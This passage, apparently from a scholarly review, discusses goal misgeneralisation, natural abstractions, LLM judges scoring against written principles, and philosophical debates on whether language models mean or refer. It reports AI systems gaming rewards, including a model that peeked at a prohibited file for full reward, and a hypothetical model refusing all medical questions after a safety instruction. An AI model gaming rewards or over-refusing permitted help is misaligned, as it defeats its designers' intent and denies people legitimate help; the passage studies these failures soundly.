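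The reward was correct at every step, since the agent earned points if and only if it reached the coin, but running to the end earned just as much during training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) would call this training ambiguous, because the same policies were optimal for both goals in every training situation. Which goal the agent learns then depends partly on which is easier to learn, and moving right is probably easier than recognising a coin.

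Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues makes it hard even to say what the correct reward would be. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. If the designer wanted lines, the agent had the wrong goal, but nothing in training had favoured shape over colour.

An agent can misgeneralise even when it has the relevant evidence. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert bot that always did so. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, although it could observe its reward falling.

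More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. If the coin were out of place in only one level in a thousand, an agent that always ran to the end would lose at most 0.01 points per level on average, so training would do little to correct this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses such rare cases by minimising the largest expected regret instead of maximising the average reward. Regret is the gap between the reward the agent gets and the best it could have got. On a level with the coin out of place, running to the end can lose the agent the full 10 points, however rare such levels are. The paper proves that this objective is robust to goal misgeneralisation in the situations the paper defines. The designer still has to provide levels that separate the two goals, either by thinking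 of the difference or by generating levels varied enough to include it.

Modern AI systems go through several stages of training, which makes their goals harder to predict. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied agents from more than 100 training pipelines in over 250 new environments each, aiming to predict an agent's behaviour from its training stages. The reward itself may also be wrong. Bengio and colleagues (2025) note in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an agent can learn the wrong lesson from a goal that was already badly specified.

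### Whether human-like concepts make pointing easy

An optimist can reply that these problems will be milder in practice than in theory. If capable systems form roughly the concepts that people have, a few examples may be enough to pick out the right one. Wentworth, who posed the pointers problem, has also developed this reply. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he divides the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims: many kinds of minds will converge on similar abstractions, humans mostly use these abstractions, and the abstractions consist of the information about one part of the world that remains relevant far away.

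Wentworth's evidence includes how quickly babies learn words. There are 2 to the power of 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> ways to divide images of a million bits into apples and non-apples, yet a baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples. The baby must already have a short list of likely concepts. If an AI had much the same list, teaching it a task concept might take just as few examples.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about when concepts carry over. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and that each has latent variables that account for everything the observations have in common. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variables Bob uses. She can have it if and only if either observation alone is enough to determine her variable:

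$$\Lambda_A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

If each observation determines Λ_A, then Λ_A is part of what the observations have in common, so Bob's variables must contain it. Conversely, Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his latent variable, so Alice has no guarantee that his variables contain Λ_A unless each observation determines it. The temperature of a gas is an example. Every large region has the same temperature, and once you know it, the details of one region give you no information about another. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the conclusion.

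This is encouraging for temperature, and perhaps for cups. If either of two photographs is enough to establish that the cup is on the shelf, a system that explains everything the photographs have in common must contain that information somewhere. But the theorem does not show where, and the function that extracts it may be hard to find. The theorem also covers only what the observations at least approximately determine, whereas the pointers problem is most serious for things they leave open, such as the missing friend's happiness or the truth of an answer. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on natural latents for having too few worked examples of different kinds of concept.

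Experiments on language models lend the hypothesis some support. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that language models form representations that predict people's judgements about concepts and align closely with patterns of brain activity. Xu and colleagues found that this agreement is limited for features that involve the senses and movement.

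Whether different networks converge on the same representations is more disputed. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, is that they do as they become more capable. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can score as more similar just because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The same items were still close neighbours across networks, but the distances between them differed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can make the overall convergence disappear, so the question remains open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates relations from distances at both the local and the global scale, because earlier comparisons had mixed the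 two.

Agreement about neighbours is useful for pointing a reward at a concept, but not enough. Two networks may both place cups near mugs and far from horses, and still draw the boundary of "cup" in different places. For example, both are likely to place a photograph of a cup close to a real cup, even if only one of them counts the photograph as a cup.

A more direct test is to find a concept inside a model and use it in the reward. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) tried this on a language model that could earn full reward either by peeking at a prohibited file or by learning a pattern in the answers. The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states, to find a direction in those states, and adjusted the reward according to a score along that direction. Peeking fell to 0.4% or less in every version trained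 this way. Honest solutions reached 48% to 60% when the score came from the model being trained, and 71% when it came from a frozen copy of the original model. Some researchers hope eventually to go further and redirect an AI's planning towards such a concept, which Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* describes as retargeting its search.

This is good evidence that a designer can sometimes point a reward at something a model has learned. As with the gosling, fixing the representation that supplies the score seems to help. But the designers already knew which behaviour they wanted to prevent and could recognise it, and both are much harder for a concept like truth. A probe can also succeed by finding something that accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself.

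Another version of the optimistic reply doesn't require anyone to locate individual concepts. The AI company Anthropic proposes that language models learn to simulate many human-like characters from their training text, and that the assistant people talk to is one of them. Developers could then select a whole character, which would come with an ordinary understanding of what it means to be helpful or honest. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) accepts this account for current systems but objects that the training text contains no examples of a superintelligent AI. A model trained to superintelligence would have to extrapolate how the character behaves, and might do so differently than people would on reflection.

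## Objectives written in words and distributional semantics

A character that a model has learned to imitate comes with ordinary words attached, such as "helpful" and "honest". Many developers now put such words directly into the objective. They write a list of principles, sometimes called a constitution, or a grading rubric, and give it to a second language model that acts as judge. In one simple arrangement, the developer shows the judge *J* a prompt *x* and a response *y*, asks whether the response is harmless, and uses the probability of the answer "yes" as the reward:

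$$r(x, y) = P_J(\text{yes} \mid \text{principle}, x, y)$$

Suppose somebody asks how to make a nerve gas, and the judge scores a refusal 0.95 and a recipe 0.10. Training will then favour refusals. The judge acts as a labelling function that nobody wrote by hand. It learned to use the word "harmless" mostly from text, where the word appears only alongside other words, not actual harms.

### The company a word keeps

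The linguist Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that differences in meaning correlate with differences in distribution, the range of contexts in which a word occurs. "Oculist" occurs in nearly the same contexts as "eye-doctor" but shares fewer with "lawyer". J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps." Linguists call this idea the distributional hypothesis, and distributional semantics is the attempt to derive word meanings from distribution.

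The simplest method is to count neighbours. In this invented example, the table shows how often four words appear close to three others in some collection of text:

| Word | Near "chemical" | Near "joke" | Near "meeting" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| harmless | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| innocuous | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| harmful | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| weekly | 1 | 0 | 7 |

Each row is a vector, and a standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

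$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}$$

"Harmless" and "innocuous" score 1 because one row is exactly double the other. "Harmless" and "weekly" score only 0.08, but "harmless" and "harmful" score 0.89 because people apply both words to the same sorts of thing. Counting methods are known to have difficulty with opposites, and a judge that confused "harmless" with "harmful" would do more harm than good.

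Language models predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text before it, and doing this well requires grammar. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a good model prefers "are" to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that when researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal states, the model became worse at choosing the verb, so it had been using that information.

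Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, argue that training a model on strings doesn't mean it can represent only strings. They point out that people learn language from sounds, yet nobody concludes that people can represent only patterns of sound. This is a good answer to the view that language models merely count neighbouring words. It does not establish that the models have learned what words are about, because singular and plural are features of language itself. Harris's hypothesis that differences in meaning show up in distribution doesn't establish this either, because a learner could master the distribution without having the meaning.

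### The octopus test

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text is in this position. They imagine two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes expert at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to fight it off with some sticks. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus will fail to help.

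The argument behind the story runs roughly as follows:

1. The form of language is whatever one can observe of it, such as marks, sounds or pulses in a cable.
2. Meaning relates form to something outside language, such as sticks and bears, or what a speaker intends to get across.
3. The octopus, like a language model, receives only form.
4. Nobody can learn the relation between form and the world from form alone.
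5. Therefore the octopus, and a language model, cannot learn meaning.

The bear example is meant to make this conclusion visible in behaviour. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, replies that it tests something else. Most people have no idea how to fight a bear with sticks, and we don't conclude that they fail to understand the word "stick". Gubelmann adds two islanders, C and D, who are world-class bear fighters and talk only about fighting bears. An octopus that listened to them for long enough could give A excellent advice without touching a stick.

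Language models have now been trained on a great deal of text like C and D's, and they give sensible advice about bears. The behavioural prediction has therefore failed, at least for topics that people write about. But Gubelmann's extension makes the test easier for the octopus, because the bear is less unexpected. It leaves open what the octopus would do in an emergency that nobody on the cable had discussed.

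Harnad accepts the conclusion about meaning for his own reasons. In *Vector Grounding?*, a correspondent suggests that language models get their grounding indirectly, through other people's experience, just as blind people learn about colour from the sighted. Harnad agrees that words can pass grounding on but denies that they can start it: "Grounding, like dictionary look-up, cannot be indirect all the way down." Blind people connect what the sighted say to things they themselves have touched, heard and done. Harnad allows that different people may start from different grounded words, but a model trained only on text has none to start from.

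The dictionary argument is convincing about looking things up, but it may not cover everything a learner could do with a huge amount of text. Someone with an unlabelled street plan can't look up which city it shows, but may be able to work it out if only one city has that street pattern. Several replies to Bender and Koller depend on whether language works similarly.

### Meaning as conceptual role

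Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), argue that meaning doesn't require a link to the world. As Millière and Buckner explain, Piantadosi and Hill draw on conceptual role semantics, the view that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, though one can't point at justice and no perpetual motion machine exists. On this view, to know what "harmless" means is to know, for instance, that a harmless substance is not a poison and that a warning label suggests a substance isn't harmless. People's writing reflects these connections, so a model could learn them from text.

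The proposal suits the words in written objectives, which are usually abstract, like "justice", rather than concrete, like "stick". But Millière and Buckner list several difficulties. If the whole network determines each meaning, a change anywhere threatens to alter all of them. Taken strictly, this would mean that updating a judge on cooking changes what it means by "harmless". It is also unclear how a network of roles makes a sentence true or false. Finally, Ned Block, who developed the theory in the 1980s, included the role that concepts play between perception and action, and a model trained only on text has nothing that plays this role in any straightforward sense.

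Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue for the objection using the word "and", which should be an easy case. Logic textbooks define it by the rules that one may infer "A and B" from A and B separately, and either part from "A and B". But an electrical AND gate has the same pattern, since its output is on exactly when both inputs are on. The pattern alone therefore does not determine whether something is making a logical inference or switching a lamp. They conclude that "and" expresses conjunction only if the things it joins already have meanings.

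### Colour, cities and Newman's objection

A larger pattern might fit fewer things. Several experiments have looked for such a fit between language models and a part of the world that the models had learned about only from text.

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues took colour chips that people had named and located them in CIELAB, a coordinate system in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look. They then compared those distances with the distances between the colour words inside language models trained on text. The two sets of distances corresponded significantly, and the match was better on average for warm colours than for cool ones.

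In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and trained a linear probe to read latitude and longitude from the models' internal states. For places around the world, the probe on the largest model accounted for about 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places it had not seen in training. It did much worse on locations within New York City. When they left a whole country out of the probe's training, the probe tended to place it in the right direction relative to other places but not at the right coordinates.

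In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Patel and Pavlick studied how much help a model needs to connect such a structure to something new. They represented small grid worlds in text, gave a model a few examples of a word such as "left", and tested it on related words such as "right". Small models did poorly, but the largest version of GPT-3 could often apply words for which it had been given no examples. A few examples may therefore be enough to connect a whole family of words to a scene.

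Such results are impressive, but in 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for any attempt to get reference from structure. Bertrand Russell had argued that we can learn only about the structure of the physical world from science. Newman replied that we would then learn almost nothing about the world, because any collection of things has any structure you like, provided it contains enough things.

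The proof is short. Let *W* be a set of words and let *R(a, b)* hold when *a* and *b* are close together in a model's vector space. Take any other collection with the same number of members, and pair the words with its members by any one-to-one function *f*. Then define a relation *S* on the collection:

$$S\big(f(a), f(b)\big) \iff R(a, b)$$

The collection now has exactly the same structure as the words. For example, suppose "red" is close to "orange", and "blue" is far from both. We can pair "red" with a spoon, "orange" with the Moon and "blue" with last Tuesday, and define *S* so that it relates the spoon to the Moon but neither of them to last Tuesday. The structures match perfectly, even though "red" does not refer to the spoon.

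The obvious reply is that *S* was invented to fit the model, whereas Abdou and colleagues used CIELAB, which already existed. Once the relation is fixed, a good match is unlikely to arise by chance, because eleven colour words can be paired with eleven colours in 39,916,800 ways and most of these pairings fit badly. So despite Newman's argument, the experiments show that the text contained information about how colours look and where cities are.

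These experiments do not establish that the words inside the model refer to colours and cities. The researchers chose which relation to compare and, in the geography experiment, trained the probe on true coordinates that they supplied. If their choice is what connects the structure to the world, the model's states have derived meaning, like the clerk's numerals. Some philosophers, notably David Lewis, answer that natural relations are better candidates for reference than contrived ones, regardless of who chooses. That would exclude the spoon, but it would not always leave a single match, because a perfectly symmetrical structure fits the same things in more than one way. Turning a square grid through 90 degrees leaves every distance unchanged, so only an example can fix which way is north.

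A model's grasp of a written objective is also hard to check. One can compare a model's colour words with CIELAB, but no instrument measures harmlessness. The nearest available standard is what people judge to be harmless, and a model that closely matches those judgments could have learned about harm or only about people's opinions of it.

### Borrowed reference

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen object to a different step in the octopus argument, the claim that a language model receives only form. The model's training text consists of words that people have used to talk about things, and Mandelkern and Linzen think this history is enough for the words to refer to those things.

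They rely on the externalist theories of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, which hold that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. In Kripke's account, somebody first gives a person a name, others pick it up, and each later use refers to that person through a chain of earlier uses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example from Mandelkern and Linzen. Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her teacher. Kurt Gödel proved it, so Lucy has said something false, but she has still said it about Peano, even though her only belief about him is mistaken. If Lucy can refer to Peano while knowing so little about him, perhaps a language model can too.

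Kripke also required, however, that the person who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Somebody who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has broken the chain. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots*, assumes for the sake of argument that language models have no mental states, and so no intentions, but still concludes that they can refer. Koch argues that a user of a name only has to have no intention of using it differently, and that a model's training preserves the reference the name had in its data. Koch extends this argument to many words for kinds of things.

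Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, denies that a word's history generally explains why it refers. The argument draws on work about contrastive explanation, which asks why one thing is the case rather than another. The history of "water" may explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than to another liquid that looks the same, without explaining why it refers to anything at all. If so, giving a model's output the same history does not by itself give it the same reference.

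Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, shares Koch's conclusion but doubts the argument for it. If a woman said "Barack Obama" several times and then told us she hadn't intended to refer to anyone, we would be less sure that she had referred to him, even though she would meet Koch's condition. Koch's theory also doesn't cover words such as "every", "not" and "must", which don't name anything.

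Green prefers an idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A person who knows some Swahili grammar but not what the words mean might say "Mbwa anabweka", aware that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. Austin would call this a phatic act. The sentence still means that the dog barks, even if the speaker doesn't know that. Dust that happened to settle in the same shape would mean nothing, because grammar played no part in producing it. Green argues that because language models are sensitive to grammar, they produce real words with their usual meanings. Koch (2025), in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs*, defends the Kripkean account against this alternative. Another essay, *Does ChatGPT refer with Names*, denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, but accepts that its outputs can be true or false.

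In the Lucy example, borrowed reference lets her talk about Peano even though everything she believes about him is wrong. Similarly, a judge's "harmless" could refer to harmlessness even if the judge applies the word to the wrong responses. Externalism would let us call those verdicts mistakes, but it gives no reason to expect few of them.

### Outputs without meaning, and a problem that may not arise

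Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models' outputs are meaningless, because words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and language models have none.

Their main evidence for the first premise comes from ambiguity. In their example, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else sees the cricket bat and assumes she means that. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention seems to fix what "bat" meant. They extend this to words like "tall", which depend on a comparison the speaker has in mind, and then to all language, because somebody has to be following one set of conventions rather than another.

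For the second premise, they argue that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about cricket or caves. This is true only of the vector that enters the first layer. Millière and Buckner describe how each later layer revises a word's vector based on its context, so by the end the two uses of "bat" can have quite different representations. This removes one reason to think that the model couldn't intend anything, though it doesn't show that it does.

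A better argument starts with an imagined community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If the community produced the same texts as English speakers, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and give the same outputs. That would be a serious problem for anyone who thinks the weights alone fix meaning. But it is hard to change the meanings and keep the texts, because people write partly in response to what happens around them. If "rain" meant sunshine, the weather reports would be different. Keeping every text the same would require reassigning meanings so that the same sentences remained true, which brings back contrived relations like the one between the spoon and the Moon.

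Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not deny that the outputs are useful. We read them as if a competent speaker had written them, and often learn something true. They call what we read into the text "ersatz meaning". Harnad made a similar claim in 1990 about all computer symbols.

Gubelmann argues instead that language models never had a grounding problem to solve. The problem arose for the symbolic theory of the mind, which holds that people think in an inner language. Nobody uses the symbols of that language to communicate, so it is unclear how they come to mean something. English words, by contrast, have meaning because a community uses them according to norms, which determine, for example, when it is correct to say "this is a dog". Those norms leave patterns in text that a language model can learn. A language model would have a grounding problem of its own only if it ran on an inner language,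 and Gubelmann sees no reason to believe that it does.

Gubelmann's argument relies partly on having found no solid evidence that language models can recombine what they know as systematically as people do, and Gubelmann concedes that future research could change this. Millière and Buckner cite some relevant evidence. Feng and Steinhardt reported in 2023 that language models attach matching labels to an object and its properties, and Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that a network can develop something like an addressable memory for variables. Researchers still dispute whether these mechanisms amount to an inner language, but it is not safe to assume that language models lack anything like one.

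Harnad responded in *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding*, a dialogue with ChatGPT that Harnad used to prepare comments on a talk by Gubelmann. ChatGPT wrote most of the criticism in it. Harnad's own answer is that understanding is a matter of cognition, not of how well a tool functions, and that it still requires direct contact with the things that a minimal set of words refer to. Harnad adds that a system probably has to feel something too, but admits to having no explanation of that.

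Gubelmann and Harnad are partly answering different questions. Gubelmann explains how words in a language get their meaning, while Harnad asks what it takes for somebody to understand them. A judge could use "harmless" with its ordinary English meaning without understanding it at all by Harnad's standard. A developer can accept that, as Harnad allowed in 1990, as long as the judge gives high scores to responses that really are harmless.

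### Applying "harmless" to new cases

Knowing how people use a word like "harmless" is probably enough to judge ordinary cases. People have written at length about poisons, threats, insults and practical jokes, and have explained why some are harmless and others aren't. A judge that has learned from this writing can handle a request whose details are new, such as a new recipe that uses only familiar ingredients.

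The people who write the text a judge is trained on are sometimes wrong, though. In the 1920s, manufacturers sold radium water as a health tonic. A judge trained on the advertisements of the time could have learned how people used "harmless" and still rewarded a model for recommending the tonic. Gubelmann could reply that the norms for a word include norms for correcting mistakes. Even in the 1920s, a speaker who learned that radium water was killing people would have had to stop calling it harmless. A judge that had learned this norm would do the same once its text included reports of the deaths. But if it has no other access to the world, it can't correct the mistake until somebody writes those reports. Harnad's demand for direct contact with the world therefore has a practical point, whether or not meaning requires such contact.

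Other cases remain unsettled even when all the facts are known. Suppose a widow asks for a program that telephones her every evening in her late husband's voice. Everyone may agree about how she feels before and after the calls and still disagree about whether the service is harmless. The original goal of making diamonds left a similar question open about carbon-14. Grounding won't settle whether the service is harmless, because people whose words are as well grounded as anyone's disagree about it. The judge will still return a number, and training will treat that number as the answer.

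Training can also make difficult cases more common, as with the photograph of the cup. A judge that has learned mainly what harmless text sounds like will reward responses that only sound harmless. This weakness may not show in ordinary cases, where harmless responses usually sound harmless too.

### Values stated as text

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that written values have a more basic fault. It uses "values-as-text" for any method that states values in ordinary language without a theory of what values are or how they fit together. Its examples include Anthropic's constitutional method and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave.

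In their central example, a developer has told a model to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could help the student pass by giving the answers, help the student learn by refusing, or perhaps do some of both by explaining the ideas without giving the answers. The word "helpful" doesn't specify which to do, so the model has to interpret it in each new situation, with no guarantee of consistency. If a developer adds "but be safe" after something goes wrong, the model might start refusing all medical questions, and nobody can predict this from the text. Asking the user for clarification only postpones the problem, they argue, because the model still needs some idea of what would count as a good answer. Written objectives can also be slogans. Someone who contributes "Family Values" to a public consultation may be stating a considered view about child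 welfare or just showing which side they are on.

Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value" that structure values much as a grammar structures sentences, without deciding what anyone says. One existing method interviews people about difficult choices and records what they pay attention to. A participant asked how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion might focus on whether the reply is kind and supportive, whereas an ordinary survey would record "pro-life" or "pro-choice".

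The exam example illustrates the problem well but does not measure it. Researchers could test how much a judge's verdicts vary from one case to the next. More structure also probably does not remove the need for interpretation. Edelman and colleagues exempt the law from their criticism because it has precedents and procedures for interpreting rules. But precedents are also written in words, and a court still has to decide whether a new case is like an old one. Precedents add a record of earlier decisions and the reasons for them, which limits what a court can do next. A developer could give a judge such a record without settling what values are. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

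In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They started from four influential papers, collected 576 that cite them, and kept those in which values were a central concern. Two annotators read each paper and answered a list of questions about it. Of the papers reviewed, 79% neither defined nor described values. Preferences served as a stand-in for values in 82%, and principles in 9%. In 91%, the text did not indicate whose values the system should follow.

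The exact percentages deserve some caution. All four starting papers are about learning from human feedback or preferences, so the papers citing them unsurprisingly rely on preferences. The sample also ends in 2024. Smart and colleagues put the average agreement between annotators at around 85%, but their figures for individual questions average about 70%. Annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, but the score corrected for chance is only 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The corrected score was higher, at 0.47, for whether a paper treats values as preferences or principles.

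Even allowing for a large margin of error, most of these papers left the word undefined. This may not matter when people supply the judgements, since a labeller can recognise a cruel reply without a theory of cruelty. It matters more as developers replace labellers with language models, a trend that Smart and colleagues also describe. The model then takes both the principle and its interpretation from text. If nobody has said what the principle means or whose judgement settles a dispute, developers have little to check the model's outputs against.

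## What separates representing a task concept from correlating with it

A judge's verdicts on harmlessness can correlate both with harm and with people's opinions of it. To say that they represent only one of these, we need an account of what representation requires beyond correlation.

### Smoke cannot be mistaken

Unlike a mere correlate, a representation can be false. Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause it, and a forest ranger can use it to find one. When a machine at a concert produces smoke without a fire, somebody who calls the fire brigade is mistaken, but the smoke itself is not false. Coelho Mollo and Millière give an example of a representation that can be false: neurons in the visual cortex that normally fire at edges. These neurons can also fire when a person looks at Kanizsa's triangle, a figure in which people see the sides of a triangle that nobody has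 drawn, and they then misrepresent the scene.

A high correlation between a detector's output and the presence of cups does not determine what counts as an error. Suppose a cup detector doesn't respond to one cup in twenty. We could call each of these cases an error, or we could say that the detector perfectly indicates whatever image pattern triggers it, and that one cup in twenty doesn't produce this pattern. Calling them errors requires a standard for what the detector is supposed to do, separate from what it does.

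Teleosemantics takes this standard from the biological idea of function. A heart's function is to pump blood, even if it has stopped, because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't their function because the noise didn't help animals survive. On this view, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and evolution or learning kept the state because it carried the information. A state is in error when it fails to do what its predecessors were kept for.

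The philosophers Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea developed different versions of the theory. Dretske gave a large role to learning within an animal's lifetime. In his version, a state that indicates something acquires the function of indicating it when learning puts the state in control of behaviour because it indicates that thing. Shea also counts learning from feedback as a source of functions. Without this extension to learning, the theory would hardly apply to machines, which did not evolve.

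A state can have a function and still fail to perform it most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that an animal can survive many false alarms about predators but perhaps not a single miss. So a detector whose alarms are usually false may still work well and represent predators.

### The frog and the fly

In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's retina that respond to small dark objects moving across its view. When a fly passes, the cells fire and the frog's tongue shoots out. A frog will also snap at a pellet flicked past it. The detector may have misrepresented the pellet as a fly, or it may only ever have represented small dark moving things, in which case it represented the pellet correctly even though snapping at it did the frog no good.

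Evolution doesn't obviously settle what the frog's detector represents. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly everything small, dark and moving was an insect, so a detector for small, dark, moving things also detected insects. Millikan looks at the parts of the animal that use the detector's signal. The tongue and stomach benefit the frog only if it swallows food, so on her view the signal represents food. Neander, in later work, looks at what the detector can respond to. It responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutrition, so on her view the signal represents something small, dark and moving. Shea asks which relation to the world explains how the animal succeeds in what evolution or learning has shaped it to do, which makes food a large part of the answer.

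Coelho Mollo and Millière think worries about such indeterminacy are misguided, because a scientific theory of representation only has to explain behaviour. This is reasonable for a biologist, who can predict when the frog's tongue will strike under either description. The choice of description matters more to the designer of a reward. A detector that responds to a photograph of a cup on a shelf is like a frog that strikes at a pellet. It could be wrong about the photograph, which would make it a faulty detector for the intended goal, or right about something else, which would make it a working detector for a different goal.

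### The argument from fine-tuning

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a language model's states can meet both of their conditions for reference, which are carrying information about the world and having the function of carrying it. The first condition is easier to meet, because the training text was written by people who deal with the world. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still talk about it because others have.

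The function is harder to establish. A model's immediate task is to predict the next token, and its success depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that prediction can also serve a further function, most clearly in fine-tuning on human preferences. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and always prefer the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods. Training then makes the preferred answers more probable. Internal states that carry information about the relevant facts help the model produce such answers. Training preserves the states for that reason, which gives them the function of tracking those facts. If the model later invents a fact, it misrepresents the world, as the visual neurons do with Kanizsa's triangle. The argument applies only to subjects on which the fine-tuning emphasised accuracy.

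*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that pre-training, in which a model first learns to predict text, does not penalise a false sentence for being false, whereas human feedback can. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that fine-tuning for truthfulness can turn a model's internal states into beliefs.

More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that pre-training is sometimes enough. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers found directions in its internal states that encode whether a square is empty, holds the current player's piece, or holds the opponent's. When they changed the encoding of one square from the opponent's piece to the player's, the network predicted moves that fitted the altered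 board. Tracking the board had helped it predict moves, which is the kind of history the theory requires. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen only in limited domains, however, because few have rules as strict as Othello's.

Even if a network's states represent the world, they may not represent it as people do. In their 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that what the states represent may be partly or fully "alien", because the network's training and its conditions for success are so unlike ours. For example, a model might have a single variable that covers both true statements and falsehoods that nearly everyone believes. The variable would carry information about the world, and training could have preserved it for that reason, but it would represent neither truth nor popular opinion. A designer who named it "truth" would be supplying part of that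 meaning themselves.

### Borrowed contact with the world

Cojocariu accepts that training selects some internal states over others, but asks what it selects them for. A frog that keeps catching pellets instead of flies goes hungry, so the world corrects its detector. A language model's training, by contrast, rewards acceptable text. Raters may check whether an answer is true, but they express this as a judgement about the text, and the model receives only a number. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world comes through the raters.

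Cojocariu also distinguishes having causes in the world from being coupled to it. A frog's fly detector stops firing when the fly leaves. Fires are among the distant causes of what a language model has learned about fire, but putting them all out would not change its weights. In Cojocariu's example, settlers take a language model from Earth to Mars. They soon use "outside" differently, because outside is now a lethal vacuum, but the model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until somebody trains it on Martian text.

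The Mars example is weaker than it looks. The settlers could describe their situation in the prompt or connect the model to a weather station, and a capable model would change its advice without further training. A newly arrived settler might also suggest a walk out of habit, and nobody would conclude that the word "outside" meant nothing to them. The example describes a failure to correct an error, which Reynolds (2026) argues in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* is separate from having content. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" has the same truth conditions whether it comes from a calibrated instrument or from a language model that has picked a typical number. But recalibrating the instrument can expose a mistake, and the model by itself has no such check. Reynolds therefore assesses a model together with its tools, sensors and reviewers, and expects human preference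 ratings to improve conversation before they improve responsiveness to facts.

Cojocariu's point about raters is more serious. A representation can be borrowed, as nearly everyone's knowledge of uranium is, but borrowing limits what training can correct. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* presents a similar challenge from within teleosemantics, arguing that pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together and that fine-tuning redirects their states towards human beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) notes that people can alter the training text and the ratings as they like, so nothing guarantees a connection to the facts. Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a language model represents a class of appropriate writing its makers have constructed, and does not directly represent the world.

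Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts much of Coelho Mollo and Millière's approach but finds their idea of reference too thin. Rhee objects to "referential atomism", which treats reference as a link between one word and one thing. People show that they mean Paris, France, by telling it apart from Paris, Texas, connecting it with the Louvre, and accepting correction if they call it the capital of Germany. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities a referential profile, and adds that participants in the existing debate have not explained how such a profile becomes weights and activations. Rhee allows language models at most a derivative form of reference, inherited from human language. This differs from Harnad's derived meaning because the profile would exist in the model's own numerical structure, not just in a reader's interpretation.

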